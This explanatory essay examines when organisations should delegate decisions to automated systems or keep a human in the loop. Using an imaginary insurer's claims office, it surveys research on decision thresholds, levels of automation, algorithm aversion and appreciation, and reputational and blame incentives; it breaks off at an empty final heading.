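# Delegating decisions to automated systems: why people keep a human in the loop, and when they are right to

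## What is handed over when a machine decides

Automated decision-making is the use of software to settle questions that an employee or official would otherwise settle, such as whether to grant a loan, release a defendant before trial or pay an insurance claim. The software may be a list of fixed rules, a statistical model fitted to past cases, or an AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps). Organisations often keep a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. *Delegation* means letting the software's output take effect without that approval.

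In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point to more than forty government policies that require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. They argue that regulators tend to insert a person without working out what the person is for, though they take no side on whether machines should decide. They list nine roles the person might fill. The obvious one is correcting errors, but a person may also be there to carry responsibility, to treat the people affected with dignity, or to slow things down.

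An imaginary insurer decides 10,000 claims a year. It has tested a machine on past claims and found it wrong on 5% of them, which would be 500 claims a year. The manager wants to let the machine decide, but the staff want to keep approving every case. These figures cannot settle the argument, because nobody has yet measured how often the staff are wrong, what kinds of mistakes the machine makes, or whether a clerk reviewing one of those mistakes would notice it.

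### Prediction and decision

Whether an insurer should refuse a claim depends partly on a factual question, how likely the claim is to be fraudulent, and partly on how bad it is to refuse an honest claimant compared with paying a dishonest one. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) set out how the probability of an uncertain event bears on a choice between two actions when the better one depends on that event. Most of their examples are medical, but they also mention fraud detection.

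Carried over to the claims office, the reasoning runs as follows. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, *H* the loss from refusing an honest claim and *F* the loss from paying a fraudulent one. Refusing the claim costs (1 − *p*) × *H* on average, and paying it costs *p* × *F*. Refusal is therefore the better choice once *p* rises above the threshold

*p\** = *H* / (*H* + *F*).

If an insurer thinks a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, it should refuse a claim only when the chance of fraud is above 90%. If it thinks the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Two offices can therefore agree that a claim has a 70% chance of being fraudulent, yet the one with the 90% threshold will pay it and the one with the 50% threshold will refuse it.

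An office that takes only a prediction from the machine still has to choose the threshold *p\** itself. If it also delegates the decision, it accepts the machine's threshold, and with it a view of which error is worse. Somebody chose that threshold, even if only by leaving a software setting at one half.

Defensible thresholds can vary widely. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on the allocation of donated kidneys, uses the same formula, written as 1/(1 + β), where β is the harm of wrongly taking a kidney out of the standard order of offers relative to the harm of wrongly leaving it in. As β rises from 0.1 to 9 in the paper, the probability needed to keep a kidney in the standard order falls from 91% to 10%. Thresholds in cancer medicine are much lower. Dominitz and Manski cite an American guideline under which doctors consider preventive drugs once a woman's five-year risk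 of invasive breast cancer passes 1.66%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) explains that operating at a 10% probability of malignancy means accepting surgery on up to nine patients with benign tumours for every patient with a malignant one, or up to nineteen at a 5% probability. It advises setting the threshold on medical rather than statistical grounds. By the same reasoning, whoever answers for the treatment of claimants should set the insurer's threshold, and the data scientist should supply the probabilities.

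The accuracy figure also depends on the threshold. A machine that is "wrong on 5%" at one threshold would make a different number of errors, and different kinds of errors, at another. Of 10,000 claims, paying five hundred fraudulent ones and refusing five hundred honest ones are both 5% error rates. Some bad estimates do no harm because they don't change the decision. If the true probability of fraud is 40% and the machine estimates 20%, an office with a 90% threshold for refusal pays the claim either way.

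Dominitz and Manski show that when the prediction model is correct and the data are plentiful, one team can build the predictor and another can choose the threshold later without making decisions worse. They caution that when a model's form cannot match the true probabilities, as is the case for many models in use, the threshold from the formula may not be the best one. Choosing the model and threshold together then sometimes gives a smaller worst-case loss. An insurer that buys a predictor and sets its own threshold should therefore check how claims turn out at that threshold before relying on the formula.

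### From advice to audit

For decades, engineers have used scales to describe how people and machines share work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can be manual, partly automated or fully automatic. A claims-processing system might collect all the documents and estimate the probability that each claim is fraudulent, while staff still decide whether to pay and issue the payments.

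For someone deciding whether to hand over the choice itself, four arrangements cover most of the ground.

| Arrangement | In the claims office | Cost in staff time | Control that staff keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Staff decide each claim and may consult the machine | Full work on every claim | The whole decision, on paper |
| Approval of each case (human in the loop) | The machine proposes to pay or refuse; a person must confirm | A shorter look at every claim | A veto, as good as the look behind it |
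| Supervision (human on the loop) | The machine pays and refuses; staff watch and can step in | Watching, plus work on the claims they stop | Intervention, if someone notices in time |
| Rules and audit | Managers set the threshold and exclusions, then check results | Mostly setting up and sampling | Policy for all claims, but no say in a single claim before it takes effect |

Delegation starts at supervision, because under advice and approval nothing happens until a person acts. Those two arrangements take a lot of people's time, since the reading grows with the number of cases however good the machine becomes. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents at the AI company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees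 half of the working week. An insurer whose volume holds steady at 10,000 claims is under less pressure, but it too saves little if checking a claim takes a clerk nearly as long as deciding it from scratch.

An office that treats its machine as advisory may also hand over more of a decision than it realises, even when staff make the final choice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts, who had the final say throughout, chose that option 86% of the time. Following the agent was not in itself an error, because these were judgement calls, where more than one answer can be reasonable. But because the agent's preference was assigned at random, the analysts'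 agreement with it can't be explained by the agent favouring the better option.

Approval has a similar weakness. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have lost interest and approve things they should not. With the user as "approver", the agent works alone and asks for approval only when it meets an obstacle or is about to take a consequential action. This leaves the user much less to read, but the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential, and Feng et al. doubt that it can do so reliably.

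People who stop approving each step of an automated system's work do not necessarily watch it less closely. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes Anthropic's usage records for its coding agent, Claude Code, which show new users interrupting the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. The experienced users also let more actions through without prior approval, having moved from approving in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong. How well that transfers to insurance claims depends on what a late intervention can repair. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, describes an arrangement in which users can correct, override and compensate for automatic decisions afterwards. A programmer can usually restore yesterday's code, but a wrongly refused claimant may have spent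 the winter without a boiler by the time the insurer pays.

Choosing a row of the table depends on more than the machine's accuracy. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a modest one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. If a machine does better than the staff, that is a strong reason to use its output, but the choice of arrangement also depends on how much work it takes to read that output, whether late corrections work, and why the office wanted a person there.

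### Two opposite mistakes

An office can refuse to use a machine that would do better than its staff, or trust one that does worse. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, call the first *disuse* and the second *misuse*. Disuse can come from what psychologists call algorithm aversion, a preference for a human's judgement over a machine's even when the machine is more accurate. Misuse can come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

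People who argue about delegation often rely on evidence from other cases. In a dispute over automating claims decisions, the manager may cite experiments in which people rejected an accurate algorithm, while the staff cite a clerk somewhere who approved an absurd refusal because the screen recommended it. Both stories can be true without settling how well this machine and these staff would decide these claims. People who distrust all algorithms will still be right about the bad ones. And a clerk's failure to catch a machine's error tells us little about how that clerk would have decided the claim alone, so it is weak evidence against using the machine.

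The same reviewer can make both mistakes. Suppose every claim ends in payment or refusal, and a clerk reviews all 10,000 of the machine's proposals. Changing any of the 9,500 correct proposals creates an error, while changing any of the 500 wrong ones fixes an error. The clerk could easily reverse several hundred good proposals on hunches about certain kinds of claimant, and miss most of the bad ones because they look routine. The manager would see the reversals as distrust of the machine, and the staff would see them as diligence. They can't tell who is right from the number of overrides (human decisions that depart from the machine's recommendation), because it includes both harmful and useful changes.

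### How much people already hand over

Many people are willing to involve machines in serious work. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, covers 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. Over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, according to *Enabling independent research*, Anthropic's announcement of the study, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mainly give AI tasks for which they won't be held accountable.

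An AI model sorted the conversations into four tiers by how reversible the task was, who would see the result and how much harm an error would do. A task counted as consequential if it affected outsiders, was difficult to undo or had a high financial or operational impact inside an organisation. This tier included both budget forecasts and client emails that need careful wording. The top tier, high stakes, was for irreversible tasks or those with major public, financial or legal impact, such as regulatory filings. Consequential tasks made up 44% and high-stakes tasks 12%, and the summary's "over half" is the 56% total. These percentages exclude the 34% of conversations that contained no task to assess. The two upper tiers made up about 37% of all conversations.

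"Delegating" here also includes cases where a person approves the output before it takes effect. In 72% of conversations, the person led and the AI assisted. People used the output unchanged in 21% of conversations about the most trivial tasks and 13% of those about high-stakes ones. So they mostly handed over drafting and analysis and kept the final decision. But substantial reworking of the output peaked at 60% for consequential tasks and fell to 52% for high-stakes ones, where more people only asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry that oversight may weaken where it matters most.

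The percentages are approximate because, for privacy reasons, the researchers could not check the AI's labels against the conversations. The data also do not describe offices like the insurer's, because Anthropic excluded customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and those who build on its models through its programming interface. The remaining users were individuals who chose to use a chatbot and could ignore its output, whereas a claims clerk whose employer is about to install a machine has not chosen it and may not be allowed to ignore it.

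Even among these willing users, the amount of control people gave up varied both between and within kinds of task. The AI did most or all of the work in 59% of conversations about making presentation slides and in 5% of those about personal medical guidance, but within nearly every kind of task some people kept close control while others gave up almost all of it.

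## Finding out what lies behind an individual's reluctance

The insurer's staff all want to keep approving every claim, but their reasons may differ. One clerk may have watched the machine refuse an obviously honest claimant. Another may think that no machine should decide whether a family gets money for a new boiler, and a third may trust her own judgement. In the strict sense, they are algorithm-averse only if the machine is more accurate than they are, and this office has not yet made the comparison. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, also recognise "softer" forms, in which people prefer a human decision-maker without clear evidence about who performs better. Researchers use both meanings, as *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* points out, so two studies of "aversion" may have measured different things.

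### After a visible mistake

The name comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They had to forecast real business students' percentile ranks in their class from facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made its forecasts from the same facts.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time. Another made 15 forecasts of its own with the same feedback, a third saw its own forecasts and the model's side by side, and the last had no practice round. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

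People who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat them. Betting on themselves cost them money, since the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own $1.38. The same thing happened in two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants, who ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task on which people made nearly twice as much error as the model. It also happened when 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, rather than their own. In the remaining study, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and they were still reluctant to bet on the model under three payment rules.

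Across the five studies, 741 people saw both forecasters make predictions, and 610 of them saw the model do better. If only those 610 are counted, the effect is no longer statistically significant in the smaller airline study, but it is significant in the larger repeat.

In all four studies that compared groups, watching the model make forecasts lowered participants' confidence in it, whereas watching the human forecaster lowered confidence in the human in only one. Most participants who were equally confident in the two chose the human.

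### Before any mistake

People who have not yet seen a machine fail often prefer it. Even in the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had no practice round leaned towards the model or were indifferent.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. They then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, and a chance to revise the guess. Some participants read that the figure came from an algorithm, the others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

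weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who moves from 143 pounds to 153 has gone half the distance and scores 50%. The average score was 45% when the label said "algorithm" and 30% when it said "people". The researchers call this preference *algorithm appreciation*. They found it again when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%). They also asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision-making, to predict the attraction result, and on average these specialists expected the opposite.

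One of their experiments used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues, without the practice round. Of 403 participants, some had to choose between the model and another participant, and 88% of them chose the model. The rest had to choose between the model and themselves, and only 66% chose the model. Some of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore attachment to one's own judgement. A clerk whose job the machine might take over is also choosing between the machine and themselves.

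Experience seems to strengthen people's attachment to their own judgment. When Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public, the professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. Given algorithmic advice, the public made more accurate forecasts than the professionals did. That accuracy comparison rests on only three scored forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong. Still, a manager who reads a senior clerk's resistance as a verdict on the machine may be mistaken, because the clerk may give colleagues' advice just as little weight.

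### How much trust one error should cost

The charge of irrationality depends on what people knew about the machine before it failed. Suppose a clerk is 90% sure that the machine suits her kind of claim, in which case it errs 5% of the time. She leaves a 10% chance that it does not suit them, in which case it errs 40% of the time. Then she sees it get a claim wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the chance that the machine does not suit her claims becomes

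(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.040 / 0.085 ≈ 47%.

Before the error, she should have put the chance of the machine getting the next claim wrong at 8.5%, and now she should put it at about 21%. If she gets 12% of claims wrong herself, she was right to prefer the machine until it made the error, and she is right to prefer her own judgment now.

Her own mistakes don't have this effect, because after years in the job she knows her error rate fairly well. One more bad decision leaves her estimate at about 12%. So a person can hold a machine and a human to the same standard and still lose faith in the machine faster, because she knows less about it.

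Some of the evidence fits this account. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Those who had seen its forecasts expected about 15. They had correctly learned that the model was worse than they had supposed, although their estimate was still much too high. In the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller or the human's became larger. People who simply objected to machines would not respond to the figures this way.

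The kind of error matters too. A good machine will sometimes get a borderline claim wrong, but it should rarely refuse a claim for flood damage because the form gave the date in an unusual format. If a suitable machine would make that kind of mistake once in 1,000 claims and an unsuitable one once in 50, a single instance raises the clerk's probability that the machine is unsuitable from 10% to 69%. Staff who dwell on one absurd case may therefore be reasoning better than a manager who responds by citing the machine's average performance.

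A long record weakens the excuse. In the clerk's example, an error multiplies the odds that the machine is unsuitable by 8 (0.40 / 0.05), while each correct decision multiplies them by about 0.63 (0.60 / 0.95). Five correct decisions more than cancel one error. If she has watched 20 decisions and seen one mistake, the chance that the machine is unsuitable is about 1 in 7,000. A clerk who still talks about that one mistake is ignoring the 19 correct decisions.

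The record also has to compare the machine with the alternative. Disappointment with the machine is a reason to think less of it, but not to switch to something worse. Participants who saw both sets of forecasts could compare their own errors with the model's over 10 or 15 results, and most saw the model do better, so sensible updating can't easily explain all of their reluctance. In the larger airline study, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at people who thought the model more likely than themselves to give perfect answers. Among those who had not seen it perform, 63% bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. That eight-point gap looks like the mistaken part of the reluctance, and it is much smaller than the word "aversion" suggests.

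Fifteen forecasts is also a short record for judging the model, because its average error was 23 percentiles and people's was 27. There is much less room for honest doubt when an office has compared its staff with the machine on a thousand claims, provided next year's claims resemble the ones it tested.

### What people expect of a human

Some people accept that the machine is better on average but still choose the human because they hope for an exact answer. In nine experiments with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*) found that people have "diminishing sensitivity" to error, meaning that the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12.

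This makes an erratic forecaster attractive. Suppose the insurer needs estimates of repair costs. The machine is always off by £1,000. A human assessor is exactly right half the time and off by £2,400 the other half, so his average error is £1,200. If the manager's dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, it averages about 32 with the machine (the square root of 1,000) and about 24 with the assessor (half the square root of 2,400). The manager therefore prefers the assessor, although the assessor's average error is larger.

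Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes how the researchers tested the effect of uncertainty. They gave participants forecasting tasks that varied in predictability and let them choose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. Nobody, including the algorithm, could be exactly right as often on the less predictable tasks. Yet participants were more likely to rely on themselves for these tasks, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

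Gambling on the assessor makes sense if an estimate is worthless unless it is almost exact. But an insurer that loses a pound for every pound of error should use the machine, and most offices that process claims in bulk are closer to this second case.

Dietvorst suggests that people may think a machine that learns has a better chance of making near-perfect forecasts than one that does not, even if their past results are identical. Many people doubt that machines learn at all. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) showed 200 online participants a record of personality assessments, 80% correct and 20% incorrect. Half read that the record was a psychologist's, and half that it was an algorithm's. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.8 and the algorithm's at 4.5. They also trusted the psychologist slightly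 more, at 5.0 against 4.6.

In a study of 400 people, evidence that the algorithm's accuracy had risen from 60% to 80% over a year raised trust in it from 4.5 to 5.0, the same level as trust in the psychologist. The same evidence about the psychologist made no difference. Reich and colleagues asked 300 other people to choose between a psychologist and an algorithm, with a chance of a bonus for picking the accurate one. The algorithm was chosen by 27% when participants knew nothing about its record, 51% when they knew it was right 80% of the time, and 66% when they also saw that it had improved to reach that figure.

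The belief that a machine can't learn is true of only some machines. A fraud model that the vendor never updates after training will keep making the same mistake, however often staff correct it. Reich and colleagues also found that 67% of people preferred the software's estimate of an artwork's quality to their own when it was called a "machine learning algorithm", compared with 44% when it was called an "algorithm". People couldn't tell from the label whether anyone would correct that particular program after an error. A clerk who doubts that a system can learn deserves an answer from whoever maintains it.

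### Moral and personal decisions

Other objections have little to do with accuracy. In nine studies reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), participants did not want machines to make morally relevant decisions in driving, law, medicine or the military. Bigman and Gray attribute this partly to a perception that machines can neither fully think nor feel. The aversion remained even when the decisions turned out well, so a lower error rate would not have removed it. One remedy they explored was to limit the machine to an advisory role.

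Language models have made it possible to test how firm such objections are, because people can now read a machine's reasoning before they judge it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) took dilemmas from a *New York Times* ethics column and compared the columnist's answers with those of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The study randomly assigned 642 people to three conditions. Of those who saw only the dilemma, 72.6% said they would rather have advice from a human expert. Among those who read both answers, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were labelled, and 46.3% did when the sources were hidden.

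The last two figures suggest that knowing the source lowered support for the model by about seven percentage points. The larger drop, from 72.6% to 53.2%, is harder to interpret because the question changed as well. The first group said whom they would prefer to hear from, while the second said which answer was more useful. A person might find the machine's answer more useful and still want to talk to a human. All three groups were also judging advice, which they could ignore, and people may be stricter about a machine whose decision takes effect.

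People may also distrust the values that they expect a machine to apply. Myers and Everett ran four studies with 2,604 participants for *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. They found that people expect artificial advisers to favour the greatest total benefit, and distrust advisers who reason that way. In the claims office, a clerk might suspect that the machine would refuse a few honest claims to keep premiums down. She has a point if the threshold for refusal is low, and the manager can show her what it is.

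The largest recent reviews confirm that the kind of decision matters greatly. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI if they both think it more capable than a human at the task and see no need for the decision to be personal; otherwise, they prefer the human. Forecasting sales meets both conditions, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school. Coders, not participants, rated each task on these conditions, so the result is better evidence of which tasks provoke aversion than of why a particular person objects.

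Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. Averaged over all tasks, they found an aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is conventionally a small effect. They argue that the resistance depends strongly on context, is changing fast, and often comes from the way researchers study it. A manager therefore can't assume that staff will dislike a machine just because people in general do.

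Paying a claim for a cracked windscreen probably meets both of Lu's conditions for most people, but refusing a widow's claim on her husband's life insurance probably fails the second. A clerk who would happily delegate windscreen claims can therefore refuse to delegate the widow's claim without being inconsistent.

### Keeping some control

Many reluctant people will accept a machine if they can change its output a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast school students' percentiles on a maths test and told them that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could use the model's forecasts only unchanged, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

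The size of the adjustment hardly mattered. In a later study with 816 online participants, 47% chose the model when they could not alter its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move them by up to ten percentiles, 71% with five and 68% with two. Most people did not use all their leeway. Those who could move a forecast by two percentiles moved it by 1.3 on average. In a further study, people who had been able to adjust the model lost less confidence in it after learning about its errors.

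These participants forecast more accurately than those without the right to adjust, because more of them used the model and their changes were too small to do much harm. Other participants could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount. In a study of 1,040 people, this option was as popular as small adjustments but left accuracy no better than when people had no right to adjust. The difference matters to the insurer, which can let a clerk change a payout by 2% but can't set a similar limit on changes to a refusal, because the only way to change a yes-or-no decision is to reverse it.

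Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured how keeping a human in the loop affects acceptance and accuracy. Their 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, also forecast maths percentiles. Before each block of five forecasts, they chose to receive recommendations from either a statistical model or another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had selected recommendations that differed by no more than two percentiles between the sources. For 108 participants, the recommendation took effect unchanged, which is full delegation. The other 184 could change it freely.

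Even under full delegation, participants chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them change its recommendations raised that by 7 percentage points but made the final forecasts slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4. Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, but they were slightly less likely to change the worst ones. They changed 60% of the worst quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles off, and 64% of the rest. They also made smaller changes to the bad recommendations than to the others.

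The loss of accuracy is small, and the participants had only the nine facts about each student that the model had already used. Real reviewers may have more. The worst recommendations were probably for students whose results were unusual for their profile, which nobody could have seen from the profile. A clerk with private information, meaning relevant facts that the machine lacks, might do better. But these participants had no feedback and could not have known that they were doing harm. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, they answered 75 on average, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

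The two sets of experiments produced different results on accuracy because they compared the right to adjust with different alternatives. In the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, people who rejected the model used their own, much worse forecasts, so anything that got them to use the model improved accuracy. In those of Sele and Chugunova, everyone started from an equally good recommendation whichever source they chose, so greater acceptance of the model could not improve the results, and people's adjustments made them less accurate. Letting staff adjust a machine's output may therefore help an office where they would otherwise ignore it, but may lose some accuracy in an office that could delegate outright.

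### Questions for the objector

A manager who wants to know which of these motives is at work can ask.

| Question | Motive it can reveal | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did you object before you saw it make a mistake? | Trust lost after an error, if not | Its record on many more claims |
| Would you keep a colleague who made the same mistakes? | A stricter standard for machines | Both error rates, side by side |
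| How often do you change your mind when a colleague disagrees? | Attachment to one's own judgement | The clerk's own results on the same claims |
| Would you rather be slightly wrong every time, or often exact and sometimes far out? | Hope of a perfect answer | What large and small errors cost the office |
| What happens after it gets a claim wrong? | A belief that it can't learn | The maintainer's account of how errors lead to changes |
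| Would you accept it if you could alter payouts by 2%? | A wish for some control | A trial with capped adjustments |
| Would you mind if it only gave advice? | A moral objection to a machine deciding, if not | An argument about principle, since accuracy won't settle it |
| What do you know about these claims that it doesn't? | Private information | Examples, and a check of how they turned out |

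The answers are only a start, because people sometimes misjudge their own reasons. Participants in the ethics study by Meincke and colleagues seemed much more averse to an AI adviser when they were reacting only to the idea of one than when they saw its answers. So it is worth showing the clerk thirty real decisions, some by the machine and some by her colleagues, with the sources hidden, and asking which she would reverse. If she objects to the machine's decisions no more often than to her colleagues', their quality is probably not the reason for her reluctance.

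The most useful question to ask an objector is whether he would accept the machine if it passed a test of his own choosing. He should write the test down before anyone runs it, so that neither side can change the standard afterwards. If he asks for "fewer wrongful refusals than we make, on 500 of last winter's claims", his objection is about performance, and the office can check whether it is right. If no result would change his mind, more accuracy figures won't help. He may hold a moral view, or he may be worried about his reputation and who takes the blame when a machine-made refusal reaches the newspapers. Either may be a sound reason, but the manager needs to know which one to answer.

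The test should compare the machine with the people it would replace. Chicago Booth describes a study in which participants learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal. They then stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst attributes this to people treating human judgement as the default and asking only whether the machine reaches the target. If a clerk insists on 99% accuracy, the manager should ask how often the staff achieve it.

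## Finding out what the organisation's incentives contribute

A clerk may accept that the machine is more accurate than she is and still override it, because her manager is deciding whether her job is worth keeping. The manager may also accept that the machine is more accurate but still want the clerk's signature on every refusal, so that she takes the blame if one is reported in the newspapers. Since both already accept the machine's accuracy, better accuracy figures won't change what they do.

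### Looking skilled

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models the clerk's problem. A worker has to predict which of two equally likely outcomes will happen. He is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and only he knows which. His own information is right with probability *h* if he is skilled and *l* if he is not, and the machine falls in between:

*l* < *a* < *h*.

The manager sees the machine's prediction, then the worker's, and finally what happened. The manager uses these to estimate the chance that the worker is skilled, and the worker wants that estimate to be as high as possible.

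Suppose that half of a batch of suspicious claims are fraudulent. An unskilled clerk judges 80% of them correctly, the machine 90% and a skilled clerk 95%. Without the machine, both kinds of clerk would report their honest opinion, because being right would be the only way to look skilled. With it, the office would do best if unskilled clerks always followed the machine and skilled clerks always trusted themselves, which would give an average accuracy of 92.5%.

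Weitzner proves that this arrangement cannot last. If only skilled clerks overrode the machine, any override, even a wrong one, would prove that the clerk was skilled. If a clerk instead followed the machine to the right answer, the manager would see only a 49% chance (0.95 / 1.95) that the clerk was skilled. Every unskilled clerk would therefore want to override.

They don't all override every time, because overrides would then earn less credit and following the machine would become the better choice. The outcome is an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by behaving differently given what the manager has come to expect. Skilled clerks always report their own opinion. Unskilled clerks follow the machine when they agree with it, and when they disagree they follow it only some of the time. In this example they follow it in about 35% of disagreements, which is the rate at which both choices do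 equally well for their reputation:

| What an unskilled clerk does when she disagrees | Manager's estimate if the machine was right (69% of the time) | Manager's estimate if it was wrong (31%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the machine | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Overrides it | 28% | 65% | 39% |

So unskilled clerks override the machine in 65% of disagreements, although they are right in only 31% of them. The office's accuracy is 89.2%, slightly lower than the machine's alone. In Weitzner's own example, the accuracies are 55%, 60% and 62%, and the staff and the machine together reach 58.5%, compared with 60% for the machine alone.

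The manager may also have good reason not to buy the machine. Without it, the clerks would average 87.5%. The machine could add five percentage points if they used it well, but it adds less than two once they start protecting their reputations.

A less accurate machine makes the problem worse, which is what Weitzner means by greater uncertainty. If the machine's accuracy falls to 85%, it is still more accurate than an unskilled clerk, but she now follows it in only 14% of disagreements. This is partly because her overrides are more likely to be right, at 41% instead of 31%. Weitzner adds that skilled workers disagree with a weaker machine more often (18.5% of the time here, up from 14%), so an override is a stronger sign of skill.

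Weitzner does not fit this theory to workplace data, but cites some support for its premise, a 2013 study by Shaffer and colleagues in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. The model assumes that someone is judging the person who decides, so it can't explain why people in a laboratory bet on their own forecasts when nobody was judging them. It also applies best to decisions that are important and fairly rare. A specialist who handles a dozen factory fires a year takes longer to build a record that shows how good she is than a clerk who settles a thousand small claims, provided the clerk's office finds out which decisions were right.

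The remedies have drawbacks. An office could hide the machine's recommendations from the manager, but the people who maintain the machine need to see them, and the manager would be tempted to look. It could ask clerks for their opinion before showing them the machine's, but unskilled clerks would then lose the benefit of its advice. Pay that never depends on performance would remove the motive to show off, though Weitzner warns that it might attract mainly unskilled applicants.

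### Cover for a risky decision

A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. Before June 2011, Kentucky judges who set bail received a computed prediction of whether each defendant would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. From that month, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail when the predicted risk was below a cut-off, but the predictions stayed the same.

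*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used this change as a natural experiment. It compared the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, which had no such recommendation. It also compared cases just above and just below the cut-off, before and after June 2011, to remove other differences between the two groups.

The recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases, according to Albright's abstract on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The March 2024 draft put the increase at 50%. The judges already had the predictions, so the recommendation should have had no effect if it worked only by informing them about risk.

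Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for mistakes. When a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature behind it. The evidence for this is indirect, since the study observed judges' decisions but not their reasons. Busy judges may have followed the recommendation to save effort, or because they took it as a sign of what the legislature wanted. Still, the response was weaker among judges who served populations with more Black defendants, and Albright suggests that these judges may have expected less protection from political blame. Because of this weaker response, the recommendation widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same risk score.

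Whether a machine threatens or protects a person's reputation depends on what other people are trying to find out. Weitzner's manager wants to know whether the worker adds anything to the machine, so agreeing with it counts against the worker. In Kentucky, nobody was proposing to replace the judges. They had more to fear from a visible disaster, and a released defendant who commits a crime is much more visible than one who is jailed needlessly.

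The machine's recommendation gives a clerk cover only when she follows it. If she pays a fraudulent claim, she is safer if the machine recommended paying it, but more exposed to blame than she would have been without the machine if it recommended refusal. Clerks can therefore override the same machine too often when the office is looking for jobs to cut, and too rarely when it is looking for someone to discipline. A manager who wants to predict which will happen should ask what gets a clerk promoted and what gets her into trouble.

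### Taking the blame

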